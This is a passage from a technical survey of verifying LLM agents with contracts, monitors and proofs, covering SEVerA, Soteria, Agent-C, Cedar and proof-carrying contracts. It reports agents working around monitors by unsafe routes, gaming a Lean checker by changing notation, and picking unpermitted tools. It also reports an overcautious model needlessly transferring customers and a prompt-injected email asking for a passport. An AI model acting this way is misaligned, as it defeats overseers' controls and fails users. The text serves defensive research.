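| DafnyBench | 68.7 (10.3) | 81.6 (8.2) | 79.2 (7.9) | 89.1 (0) |
| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3 (10.6) | 44.7 (2.1) | not reported | 66.0 (0) |
| τ²-bench, retail | 11.3 (76.3) | 42.2 (0) | 49.4 (10.3) | 53.6 (0) |
| τ²-bench, airline | 13.2 (68.4) | 39.4 (0) | 44.7 (25.5) | 52.6 (0) |

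The annotation tasks used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other tasks used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Both models date from 2025 and are no longer the newest. A stronger model would probably pass the checks more often.

The zeros in the last column are what the theorem predicts, so they mainly confirm that the software works as the proof assumes. The success rates are less certain because some of the test sets were small. The GSM-Symbolic test had 47 questions, so the scores of 66.0 and 44.7 per cent represent 31 and 21 correct answers. More than half of that difference came from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on other questions from the benchmark, since SEVerA scored 53.2 per cent without fine-tuning. The airline test had 38 conversations, of which SEVerA resolved 20 and Agent-C 15. Agent-C with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 47.3 per cent, which is only about two conversations fewer than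 SEVerA.

Banerjee and colleagues argue that contracts raise success rates because they exclude shortcuts and so steer the planner towards better programs. The table's comparison does not isolate this effect, because the planner in the τ²-bench runs without contracts was also not told the formal policy. Part of the improvement may therefore come from knowing the rules rather than from having them enforced.

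They also measured how often the fallback produced the final output and how well an agent would do if it always used the fallback:

| Task | Fallback used (%) | Success with the fallback alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| DafnyBench | 7.9 | 29.3 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 21.6 | 5.4 |

The fallback is nearly useless on its own, except on DafnyBench, where many programs verify without added hints. In the airline task, the agent turned to a human employee in more than a fifth of the conversations. The policy allows this, but a company would not want it to happen much more often.

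The effect of feedback was measured only on HumanEvalDafny. When the program repeated the same prompt without naming the failed conditions, the fallback rate rose from 5.1 to 9.1 per cent and the success rate fell from 97.0 to 88.8 per cent. The full system took 18.2 seconds per program, compared with 9.8 seconds for a single model call.

### Weak contracts

The fallback for GSM-Symbolic returns the formula "0". Its syntax is valid, so it meets the contract, but it was never the right answer. Similarly, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out that a guard that blocks every output is sound.

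Banerjee and colleagues prove that adding a guard never lowers the total score on a task if the scoring rule ranks every output that meets the contract above every output that violates it. The annotation task meets this condition because a changed program counts as a failure anyway, but refunds may not. If a customer is owed 30 euros, the shop may well prefer overpaying by one euro to paying nothing.

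In practice, many contracts are too weak. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. For each one, a language model that could not see the code derived the conditions the call should meet, and human reviewers checked them. The programs had checks both before and after the call in 82 per cent of cases, but they enforced all the expected conditions in only 5.3 per cent. Other analysts might choose somewhat different conditions, but the gap is large. The checks mostly tested whether a reply could be parsed and often ignored whether its content was acceptable. One agent picked a tool outside the permitted list in all five test runs, with no attacker involved.

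Some of the worst gaps were in fallbacks. The coding agent Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a policy. The model should return "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the call. A proof would not necessarily have prevented this, because Dafny would accept "allow" as the fallback if the contract required only that the result be one of the three answers.

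Weng and colleagues triggered 38 weaknesses in the agents. Small patches that enforced the missing conditions in code stopped the original attack in every case and closed 23 weaknesses completely. Many of the others required a judgement about meaning that a simple test cannot make.

### Trusted library functions

SEVerA's theorems guarantee that the agent meets its specification only if the axioms are true. The axioms include the contracts of all library functions, and nobody proves these contracts.

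The proofs rely on assumptions that can easily be slightly wrong. Under the library's contract for the square root, the root r of x satisfies r·r = x exactly, but in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, squaring the computed square root of 2 gives 2.0000000000000004. The airline agent relies on an axiom that transferring a customer to an employee is always allowed. If the company banned transfers before an identity check, the fallback could break the policy even though its proof would still pass. The method also depends on the verified program being translated correctly from Dafny into Python.

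A program can test some of these assumptions as it runs. *Soteria* (2026) describes an agent system that also checks its tools' results. If the tool for cancelling a reservation returns a reservation whose status is not "cancelled", the tool's contract was wrong and the system halts. The check runs after the tool has acted, so it can prevent further damage but not undo the first error.

### Calls without a possible fallback

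Some contracts have no valid fallback because, for some inputs, no output satisfies them. Suppose the shop also requires each refund to be at least 5 euros. When the shop has already refunded 78 of the 80 euros, r would have to be at least 5 and at most 2. Dafny rejects every proposed fallback, which reveals the conflict before the agent is in use. The planner could restrict the precondition to orders with at least 5 euros left to refund, and the surrounding code would have to handle the other orders.

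In other cases an acceptable output exists but no simple program can find it, as with the missing proof in the annotation task. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a guarded call could then raise an error for the surrounding program to handle. The proof of that program would also have to cover the error. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) instead lets the system return the model's unchecked output, or a default value of the right type, when its retries fail. The agent always continues, but the code after the call can no longer rely on the contract.

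### Constrained decoding

A program can also enforce a contract by restricting the model as it writes. A language model assigns a probability to every next token and then picks one. In constrained decoding, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero and rescales the others so they add up to 1. If a refund must be between 0 and 30, then after an initial 3 the program allows only a 0 or the end of the number.

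This requires access to the model's token probabilities, so Banerjee and colleagues consider it unsuitable for closed models. The program must also check whether an unfinished output can still become valid, whereas a guarded call tests only finished outputs. This check is difficult for complicated rules, and *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) notes that constraints on program code often only approximate the set of valid programs.

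CRANE, the earlier method for GSM-Symbolic, uses constrained decoding, but one of its 47 answers was still invalid. CRANE guarantees only that its output so far could be the beginning of a valid formula. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) points out that the usual definition of a reliable constraint ignores the limit on output length. A model that reaches the limit may stop at "(80 − 50", which would explain an error like this one.

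Constrained decoding can also distort the relative probabilities of valid outputs. In an example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), a model writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the rule requires exactly one 1. The valid sequences 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely under the model, but constrained decoding produces 100 half the time, because the first digit is 1 half the time and 100 is the only valid sequence that starts with 1.

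A guarded call without feedback treats the three sequences equally, because it draws complete sequences and discards the invalid ones. However, only three of the eight possible sequences are valid, so all five attempts fail with probability (5/8)^5, or about 9.5 per cent. The chance of getting a particular sequence is then:

| Method | 001 | 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Constrained decoding | 25% | 50% |
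| Guarded call, five attempts, before any fallback | 30% | 30% |

The distortion is largest when the model assigns low probability to the valid tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that would otherwise begin with "The answer is" but has to begin with a curly bracket.

Several earlier studies found that constrained decoding makes models worse at reasoning, and Banerjee and colleagues cite this as a reason to avoid it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open models and attribute most of the apparent damage to differences in prompts and output formats. When these were the same, constrained decoding did as well as unconstrained decoding or better. They also prove that, for a given chain of reasoning, it cannot reduce the probability of a correct answer that obeys the rule. If Z_t is the total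 probability of the permitted tokens at step t, the answer's probability becomes

P(answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T),

and no Z_t is greater than 1. For the sequence 001, the first two factors are 1 and the third is 1/2, so the probability doubles from 12.5 to 25 per cent.

The stronger reason to use guarded calls is that their checks can be arbitrary programs, such as `noDiff`. A system can also combine guarded calls with constrained decoding, because the theorem about guarded calls covers any model, however its output is decoded.

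### Contracts that catch errors without proving correctness

*Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) combines contracts with testing because many steps in an agent's work have no complete formal specification. The system divides choosing tool calls into small steps, some run by ordinary code and others by small fine-tuned language models. Every step has a contract, and if an output violates it, the system retries, uses an alternative or stops with an error report.

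Bhat and colleagues give the example request "Search the moved report for any mention of revenue." A learned step divides this into two tasks, opening the archive folder and searching the file. Another learned step works out which task depends on which, and ordinary code puts them in order. The system makes a tool call only when every parameter has a value. These structural properties hold by construction. The system can also check that each task corresponds to an available tool, but it cannot prove that the tasks cover everything the user wanted. Bhat and colleagues state that by "verification" they mean contract checks plus testing, not a proof that the whole agent is correct.

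On four sets of tool-use benchmarks, including τ²-bench, the system improved accuracy by a median of 32 per cent relative to prompting the same model directly. Most of the gain disappeared without the layer that enforces contracts. That layer also handles retries and controls the steps and their order, so the experiment does not show how much the checks contribute by themselves.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) uses similar steps, but a search procedure assembles them into a program. The search starts from the required output and works backwards through the types that each step accepts and produces. One step expands abbreviations and technical terms in a text. A language model decides which terms to expand, and ordinary code checks that every insertion comes from a fixed dictionary and that nothing from the original is missing. The model therefore cannot invent an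 expansion, although it may still expand the wrong term. On τ²-bench and a programming benchmark, models of about 30 billion parameters scored on average 27.8 points higher with this method than with reinforcement learning on the same budget.

Neither system requires a proved fallback for every step, so both can handle tasks for which SEVerA would find no fallback. But code that uses a learned step can rely only on the conditions that the contract checks, and it must handle the case where the step fails.

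### Comparison with gradual verification

Like gradual verification, a guarded call combines a proof about known code with a run-time check. The main difference is that Gradual C0 accepts an incomplete contract and fills the gap with a check, whereas in SEVerA the contract is complete for its call. SEVerA's verifier may use only what the contract states, and it rejects the surrounding program if that is not enough.

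This makes SEVerA stricter than Gradual C0 about mistakes in the known code. Gradual C0 could accept the mistaken `2 * r` in the call to `Pay`, but with the guarded call Dafny reports an error, because r ≤ 30 does not imply 2r ≤ 30. The disadvantage is that somebody has to write the complete contract, which the planner does in SEVerA.

When a check fails, Gradual C0 stops the program, whereas a guarded call returns a substitute and lets the program continue. The substitute serves the same purpose as the fallback controller in Simplex, but its task is easier because there is nothing to recover from after a refund proposal is rejected, as there would be with a moving car. This is true only if the model's output has no effect before the check, so the model in the τ²-bench agent returns a list of proposed tool calls, and the agent carries them out only after the whole list has passed.

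## Rules over a whole sequence of tool calls

An airline's customer-service agent may cancel a reservation only if the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. To tell whether a cancellation request obeys this rule, a monitor has to look at an earlier step, in which the agent should have checked the flight records. The monitor can keep a trace of these steps and block any call that would break the rule, but the agent still has a task to complete. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one experiment in which 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

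In *Soteria*, by Mike He, Ankush Desai, Sharad Malik and Aarti Gupta, a language model first writes a plan for the task. Before the agent calls its first tool, Dafny tries to prove that the plan obeys every rule. A monitor then checks each call as the agent works.

### The cancellation plan

A plan in Soteria is a guarded transition system, which consists of states and the transitions between them. Each transition makes at most one tool call. It may also have a guard, a condition that decides whether the agent can take it. Suppose the airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only if the passenger has flown none of the flights. A language model might write this plan:

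| State | Tool call | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Look up the reservation | | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate h, the hours since booking | | Decide |
| Decide | | h ≤ 24 | Cancel |
| Decide | | h > 24 | Refused |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | | Done |

Each tool has a contract. For example, the cancellation tool guarantees that the reservation it returns has the status "cancelled". The plan also has a contract, which says that, given a valid reservation number, the plan ends with the reservation cancelled or, if the policy forbids cancellation, unchanged.

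For each state, Soteria works out a formula Σ that describes everything the verifier knows when the agent arrives there. Each transition adds its guard and the postcondition of its tool. In the state "Cancel", for instance, Σ includes h ≤ 24 and the postconditions of the first two tools. If several transitions lead to the same state, Σ joins their formulas with "or". Dafny then has to prove three kinds of conditions:

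- **Contracts:** Σ and the guard together imply the precondition of the tool that the transition calls.
- **Progress:** Σ does not contradict itself, and it implies that at least one guard is true, so the agent cannot get stuck.
- **Policy:** when the plan ends, the calls it has made satisfy every rule.

The plan above passes the progress test because every number is either at most 24 or greater than 24. If the second guard were h > 25, a booking made exactly 25 hours ago would leave the agent without a next step, and the proof would fail.

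The policy condition is about a trace, but at this stage no tool has run. Soteria therefore gives Dafny a ghost state, a set of variables that exist only in the proof. It contains a step counter and a log for each tool that the rules mention. Every call in the plan adds an entry with its step number, inputs and result. The rule about flown flights becomes:

for every entry i in the log of cancellations, there is an entry j in the log of flight checks such that step(j) < step(i), reservation(j) = reservation(i) and result(j) = true.

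Dafny must prove this at both final states. At "Refused" it is trivially true, because the agent has cancelled nothing. At "Done" the first log contains one cancellation and the second log is empty, so there is no entry j and the proof fails. The planner then receives a message that names the broken rule.

To repair the plan, the planner has to add a state that checks the flight records and a guard that lets the agent continue only if the result is true. The guard is needed because the tool may report that the passenger has already flown.

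Some rules concern where a value comes from, such as requiring the agent to take the refund amount from the reservation. For these rules, the ghost state records which tools' results went into each variable. This record doesn't show whether an amount is correct, because a refund of twice the fare would also be recorded as coming from the reservation.

A plan cannot contain cycles, so Dafny never needs a loop invariant. For longer tasks, the planner combines ready-made sub-plans, such as one for cancelling and one for refunding. Dafny proves each sub-plan separately, and the larger plan relies only on their contracts. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini and up to eight retries, Dafny fully proved 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans and 38 of 60 without them.

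### The monitor

The model that carries out the plan sees it as a flowchart that gets shorter as results arrive. It can still call any tool at any time, so the monitor checks each call in three steps:

1. Before the call, it tests the tool's precondition on the inputs.
2. It provisionally adds the call to the trace and tests the policy rules that apply to it.
3. After the call, it tests the tool's postcondition on the result.

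Suppose the model looks up a reservation and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor searches the trace for a flight check on the same reservation, finds none, and blocks the call with a message that names the missing step. The model then runs the flight check, which returns true, and its next attempt to cancel succeeds. The monitor needs no solver because all the values are known and it only has to search a list.

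If either of the first two steps fails, the model can try something else, because the tool has not acted yet. A failed postcondition ends the run, because the proof covers only runs in which every tool meets its contract. Suppose the contract of the tool that calculates h guarantees a number of at least 0, but a bug makes the tool return −3. If the run continued, the guard h ≤ 24 would be true, and the plan would go on to the cancellation even if the booking were a week old.

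After a technical failure such as a network timeout, the run continues. The model receives the error message and can try again, which is risky for payments. If the payment service pays a refund and the connection then breaks, the monitor receives no result to record, so a rule that allows one refund per order might let the model pay a second time.

Some rules require a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it. The monitor can check these rules only when the task ends. The proof is more useful for them because it shows in advance that every successful path through the plan includes the required step.

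### Partly proved plans

If Dafny cannot prove every condition within the permitted retries, Soteria uses the plan with the most conditions proved. The model's prompt then includes a warning about each unproved rule. The agent can safely run such a plan because the monitor enforces those rules anyway. Gradual C0 similarly accepts a program with an incomplete proof and checks the unproved parts at run time.

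The similarity is even closer when a step in the plan calls a language model to make a judgement. In one example, the model selects flights, and each must have enough seats for all the passengers. Dafny assumes this condition in the rest of the proof, and the agent tests it at run time. If the model's answers keep failing the test, the agent halts.

Gradual C0 leaves out a check once it has proved the condition, but Soteria's monitor enforces the rules even when Dafny has proved the whole plan. This is necessary because the model may depart from the plan. The guarantee that no call breaks an ordering rule therefore comes from the monitor. The proof mainly helps the agent finish its task by giving it a plan that the monitor will not block.

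Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the agent can make only the calls the plan allows at each point. This mode requires a fully proved plan and does not check the policy rules at run time. If a customer cancelling one reservation also asks about another, strict mode blocks the extra lookup because it is not in the plan, whereas the normal mode allows it because it breaks no rule.

### Monitors without a plan

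Earlier systems enforce rules without planning ahead. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) writes each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. In a rule for a household robot, the trigger is the action "pour", the condition is that the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, and the response is to stop. Other responses are to ask the user, have the model reconsider, or carry out a preset action. With such rules, the robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions in a test, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. However, the researchers had written the rules for the kinds of hazard in that test.

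Agent-C, which supplied the airline and retail contracts for SEVerA, focuses on enforcing rules about the order of tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop's agent that must identify a customer before it looks up an order. The rule requires that the agent has already searched for the customer's email address, that the search succeeded, and that the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C checks who owns the order in the shop's own data.

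Before each call, a solver tests whether the trace, with the new call added, has at least one continuation that satisfies all the rules. If every continuation had to satisfy them, the rule "after opening a file, close it" would prevent an agent from ever opening a file, because it might then fail to close it. Because one compliant continuation is enough, Agent-C's guarantee of full compliance covers only runs that end normally. If the agent stops while a file is still open, the run ends in an error state. The definition of a valid imprecise contract is similarly lenient, since it requires only that some consistent condition completes the proof.

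Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In 17 retail conversations where the customer tried to cheat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29 per cent of cases without a monitor and in none with Agent-C. The method assumes that no other process changes the shop's data, so two copies of the agent could still overpay on the same order.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) also allows soft rules, which an agent may break briefly if it then recovers. A contract specifies a minimum probability of compliance, a maximum deviation and the number of steps within which the agent must recover. If an agent's behaviour drifts from the contract at rate α and recovery corrects it at a higher rate γ, the expected drift is at most α/γ. This bound depends on a mathematical model of how behaviour drifts. In Bhardwaj's tests, compliance with the hard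 rules ranged from 88 to 100 per cent, so the system makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.

### Results with four models

The Soteria paper tests its system on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tool calls. It compares Soteria with the model alone, AgentSpec, Agent Behavioral Contracts and NeMo Guardrails, which has a language model judge every call. It does not test Agent-C. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule.

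The table gives percentages of tasks. The third column shows the range across the four other methods, including tasks in which the agent broke a rule. Soteria had no violations, so its figure is the same with or without such tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Completed, other methods | Best success, other methods | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 46.0–60.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0–56.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 |
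| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.0–58.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0–70.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 19.3–28.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5–42.1 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.1–38.6 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.1–53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 2.3–11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3–16.3 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
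| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0–20.9 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.9–30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

With Soteria, the agents obeyed the rules in 100 per cent of tasks, compared with 42 to 93 per cent for the other methods. This is expected because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations.

*Soteria* reports in its summary that the system raised the success rate by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best other method. The table supports this, but the smallest improvement, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Toolathlon, is the difference between four tasks and two. Haiku also completed fewer tasks with Soteria (four) than with any other method (six to nine), as did Claude Opus 4.6 (eight, compared with nine to thirteen). In these two cases the agents traded some usefulness for safety, although the paper concludes that agents need not do so.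 Some of the violations that disqualified the other methods' results were fairly minor, such as not reading a file back after writing it.

The largest improvement was for Opus on the retail tasks. Without a plan, Opus was often too cautious and handed 23 customers to a human employee. In one case it made eleven lookups, many of them repeated, and then transferred a customer whose exchange it could have carried out. Soteria's plan specified which action to take and when. The other methods received the same written policy but no ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures, so part of the improvement comes from those sub-plans.

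Most of the results come from a single run. The researchers repeated the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini five times, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec's was 48.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

They also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success (%), GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success (%), Gemini 3 Flash |
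|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 13 | 44 | 27 | 32 |
| With proof | 10 | 46 | 24 | 32 |
| With proof and sub-plans | 12 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| With proof, sub-plans and monitor | 0 | 60 | 0 | 62 |

The proof removed only three violations for each model, and the monitor removed the rest. Since Dafny could prove nearly every plan once sub-plans were available, most of the violations the monitor removed probably occurred when the model departed from its plan. The experiment did not test the monitor without a proof, so it does not show how much the proof adds to the monitor.

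In the airline and retail tasks, the agent makes a new plan each time the customer replies. This made Soteria 1.7 to 6.7 times as expensive as the model alone. With Opus, for example, an airline task cost 80 cents instead of 32. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough, Soteria was cheaper than the model alone for all four models.

### Errors in the rules

A language model wrote the first version of Soteria's rules from the policy documents. The researchers then checked them and added missing ones, which took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules in total. When they audited the results, they found and corrected further errors and omissions. The perfect compliance score therefore measures compliance with rules that people had to repair along the way. Fully automatic translation is much less reliable. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated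 only 25 to 34 per cent of descriptions correctly into a formal planning language.

The published rules still have gaps. The airline pays compensation of 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in either case. Customers may cancel business-class reservations even after 24 hours. In one run without a monitor, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class before cancelling it, which the researchers consider a violation of the policy. The formal cancellation rule would still allow this if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, because the rule requires only that some earlier lookup showed business class.

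Agent-C's refund rule has a similar gap. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card in the customer's account. The formula checks only that the payment method's identifier contains the text "gift_card", so it would also accept someone else's gift card.

### Cedar

Simple rules are easier to check for mistakes. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses its policy language Cedar to control agents' tool calls (AWS, *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call that no Cedar policy permits. The service has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

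When a company adds policies to the gateway, an automatic analysis translates them into formulas and looks for logical errors. For example, it can detect a policy that never permits anything because it requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status. It can also show whether an edited policy permits more than the old one.

The analysis cannot detect when a consistent policy differs from what its author meant. An example policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is supposed to allow refunds of 500 dollars or less, but it requires the amount to be less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars.

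Cedar's authorization engine, which decides whether a policy permits a request, is backed by machine-checked proofs. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the proofs are about a model of Cedar written in the proof language Lean. Customers use a separate Rust implementation, which the proofs do not cover directly. The developers run both versions on random inputs to check that they give the same answers.

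The analysis is feasible partly because Cedar has no loops and stores no information between requests. But without stored information, a Cedar policy by itself cannot require a flight check before a cancellation or limit the total refunded on an order. To enforce such rules, the gateway would have to include the earlier calls in each request.

The gateway also checks only the calls that pass through it, and some of the values in those calls come from the model. In one of AWS's examples, platinum customers get a discount if they order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from the login data, which the model cannot change, but the model supplies the number of items. If it enters 60 for an order of 40, the policy permits the discount. The discount tool therefore has to check the number against the actual order.

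## Proofs supplied by the agent for each action

Cedar can decide every request quickly because its rules are simple. A monitor that decides by itself can only enforce rules for which a program can work out the answer. A monitor can enforce harder rules if the agent finds a proof that each request is allowed and sends it with the request. The monitor then only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it.

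### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied this division of labour to computers that run programs from strangers. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The stranger attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. The computer derives a formula from the program, much as Dafny does, and checks that the proof establishes this formula. It can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

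The receiver doesn't need to trust the sender. If somebody alters the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the program still obeys the policy. Necula reports that network filters with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in an interpreter that tested memory accesses at run time. Necula and Lee had noted in an earlier paper that the main practical difficulty was producing the proofs. A programmer can make this easier by adding run-time checks in a few places, as in gradual verification.

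The Linux kernel has a similar problem. Users can load small programs into it, and a built-in verifier rejects any it cannot show to be safe, including many that are safe. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed that the verifier send the conditions it cannot prove to a solver outside the kernel and check the proofs the solver returns. In one example, a calculation on an unknown number can only give 0 or −134, and a later branch runs only if the result is −136. The verifier could not rule out this branch because it tracks only approximate values. The solver proved in 715 steps that the branch never runs, and the kernel checked each step.

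Sun's checker has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for a solver. The solver is not part of the trusted base, because the checker would reject a wrong proof. With the solver's proofs, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The largest proofs, at about 8 megabytes, took around three seconds to check.

### The travel contract

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, published in October 2026, Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi require a proof for every tool call. In their framework, PC2, the agent runs in a sandbox called the Airlock and can act only through the Airlock's tools.

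In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, which may favour the agency's partners. The two sides therefore sign a contract with three clauses:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.

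The clauses form a condition C on the state, which records whatever the contract is about, such as the money committed so far. Each tool has a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, can reach state s′ during the call or at its end. The model must include every response the hotel could give and every change other people might make in the meantime.

The agent sees only part of the state, its view v. Before a call with input i, it must prove the following statement:

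for every state s that has the view v and satisfies C,
D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and every such s′ satisfies C.

If at least one s′ were not required, a call that the model does not cover would pass trivially. Gradual verification excludes "false" as an assumption for the same reason.

The Airlock writes this statement itself, because an agent that could choose the statement would choose one that is easy to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have exploited a Lean submission system by changing the notation, so that a statement no longer meant what it appeared to mean. The agent writes its proof in Lean, and Lean's small core program checks it. If the check fails, the tool does not run and the agent gets an error message. It can then correct the proof or try another action.

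### Two bookings and a passport

The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros because the hotel pays the agency a commission. In a simple model of the booking tool, a call either changes nothing or adds a booking to the record and raises the amount committed by the booking's price. The second outcome would violate C, since the Belvedere has no rating. The statement the agent must prove is therefore false, so no proof of it exists and the Airlock rejects any the agent sends. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. A second request returns the same 5, because the Airlock stores the first answer.

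The Hotel Aurora gets a rating of 8, and the agent requests a room there for 900 euros. If the hotel refuses, nothing changes. If it accepts, the total is 900 euros, the rating is high enough and the passport has not moved. Lean's automatic tools can prove in one line that both outcomes satisfy C, so the Airlock makes the booking.

Next, the agent downloads its email and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, asking for the passport to be sent to x@visa.io. When the agent tries to send it, the model of the sending tool adds x@visa.io to the list of those who may have received the passport. That address is not the consulate's, so the request fails even if the Airlock does not recognise the message as an attack.

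The agent can't paste the passport into an ordinary email either, because it can't see the contents. Anything it can see may reach the company that hosts its language model, so the parties have to decide whether that company is a permitted recipient.

The Airlock also holds 300 euros as the agency's fee. To collect it, the agent must prove that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. Its first attempt fails because the visa is still pending. Once the proof succeeds, the Airlock pays without asking the family, so they cannot withhold the fee. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

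None of these requests needs a proof, because an ordinary monitor could add 900 to the running total, look up the rating and compare the recipient with a list.

### Rules that a monitor cannot decide

Proofs are useful for rules that a monitor cannot decide, such as the rule that the refund script must finish on every input. The agent has to prove this only for the script it has written. A proof can also establish that a script calculates the right refund for every possible order, which a guarded model call could not test. These guarantees hold only if the script runs as the proof assumes, so its compiler or interpreter becomes part of the trusted base.

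Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the Airlock's statement is the least restrictive safe test, given the tool models and the agent's view. Any rule that allows only safe calls must reject every call for which the statement is false, and many such rules also reject calls for which it is true. For example, a limit of 600 euros per night would keep the trip within 2,000 euros, but it would forbid a trip with one night at 900 euros and two at 500, which costs 1,900 euros in total.

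The designs differ in how much use they get out of a single proof:

| Design | Subject of the proof | Time of the proof | Use of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent in Dafny | The known code, for every value the model might return | Before the agent runs | Every run |
| Proof-carrying code | One program from outside | Before delivery | Every run of that program |
| Soteria | One plan | Before the first tool call | One plan, with a monitor |
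| PC2 | One tool call, for every outcome in the tool's model | During the task | One call |

In PC2, an agent that cannot find a proof cannot act, even if the action is safe. Lean's automatic tools handle simple arithmetic, and the agent can send harder statements to a specialised prover, which nobody has to trust. But no method finds a proof of every true statement.

The search also takes time, during which prices may rise or a hotel may cancel. The agent therefore chooses a number n and proves that its call will still be safe after up to n steps of the Airlock's control routine, which runs between calls. A larger n allows more time for the search, but the proof must then cover more possible changes.

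### The control routine and the theorem

Rejecting a call does nothing about changes that are already under way. The control routine handles these by waiting, correcting the state or ending the contract. In another example, a company's agent rents computers within a budget B. If the bill so far is b, the computers cost r per minute and shutting them down takes up to h minutes, the clause is

b + rh ≤ B.

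Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the computers cost 20 euros a minute and a shutdown takes up to five minutes. The clause then reserves 100 euros for the shutdown. If the control routine waits a minute at a time, it may wait another minute, at 20 euros, only while the bill is at most 880 euros. Above that, it has to shut the computers down. The car's monitor calculated its braking distance in the same way, and the control routine likewise has to satisfy premise 3.

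The main theorem covers any agent and any sequence of requests and supposed proofs. From the start of the contract until it closes, the state satisfies C at every instant, even in the middle of a call. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
- The tool models include every state that can actually occur.
- The control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C, and preserves C from then on.
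- The Airlock carries out exactly the call that the proof covers, once, and within the n steps.

The proof is by induction. Each operation starts in a state that satisfies C, and either the agent's proof or an advance proof about the control routine shows that C still holds afterward. The assumption about the tool models must hold whichever agent is used. Complete mediation makes this practical because the engineers who write the models can ignore anything the agent might do outside the Airlock.

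The clause must still account for what other people can do. Suppose the refund agent used PC2 and an employee could refund up to 10 euros on the same order. The clause would have to reserve those 10 euros, so with 50 of the 80 euros already refunded, the agent could refund at most 20. If the employee had no limit, the Airlock could not keep total refunds within the price, because the employee could exceed it even if the agent did nothing.

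### From the records to the world

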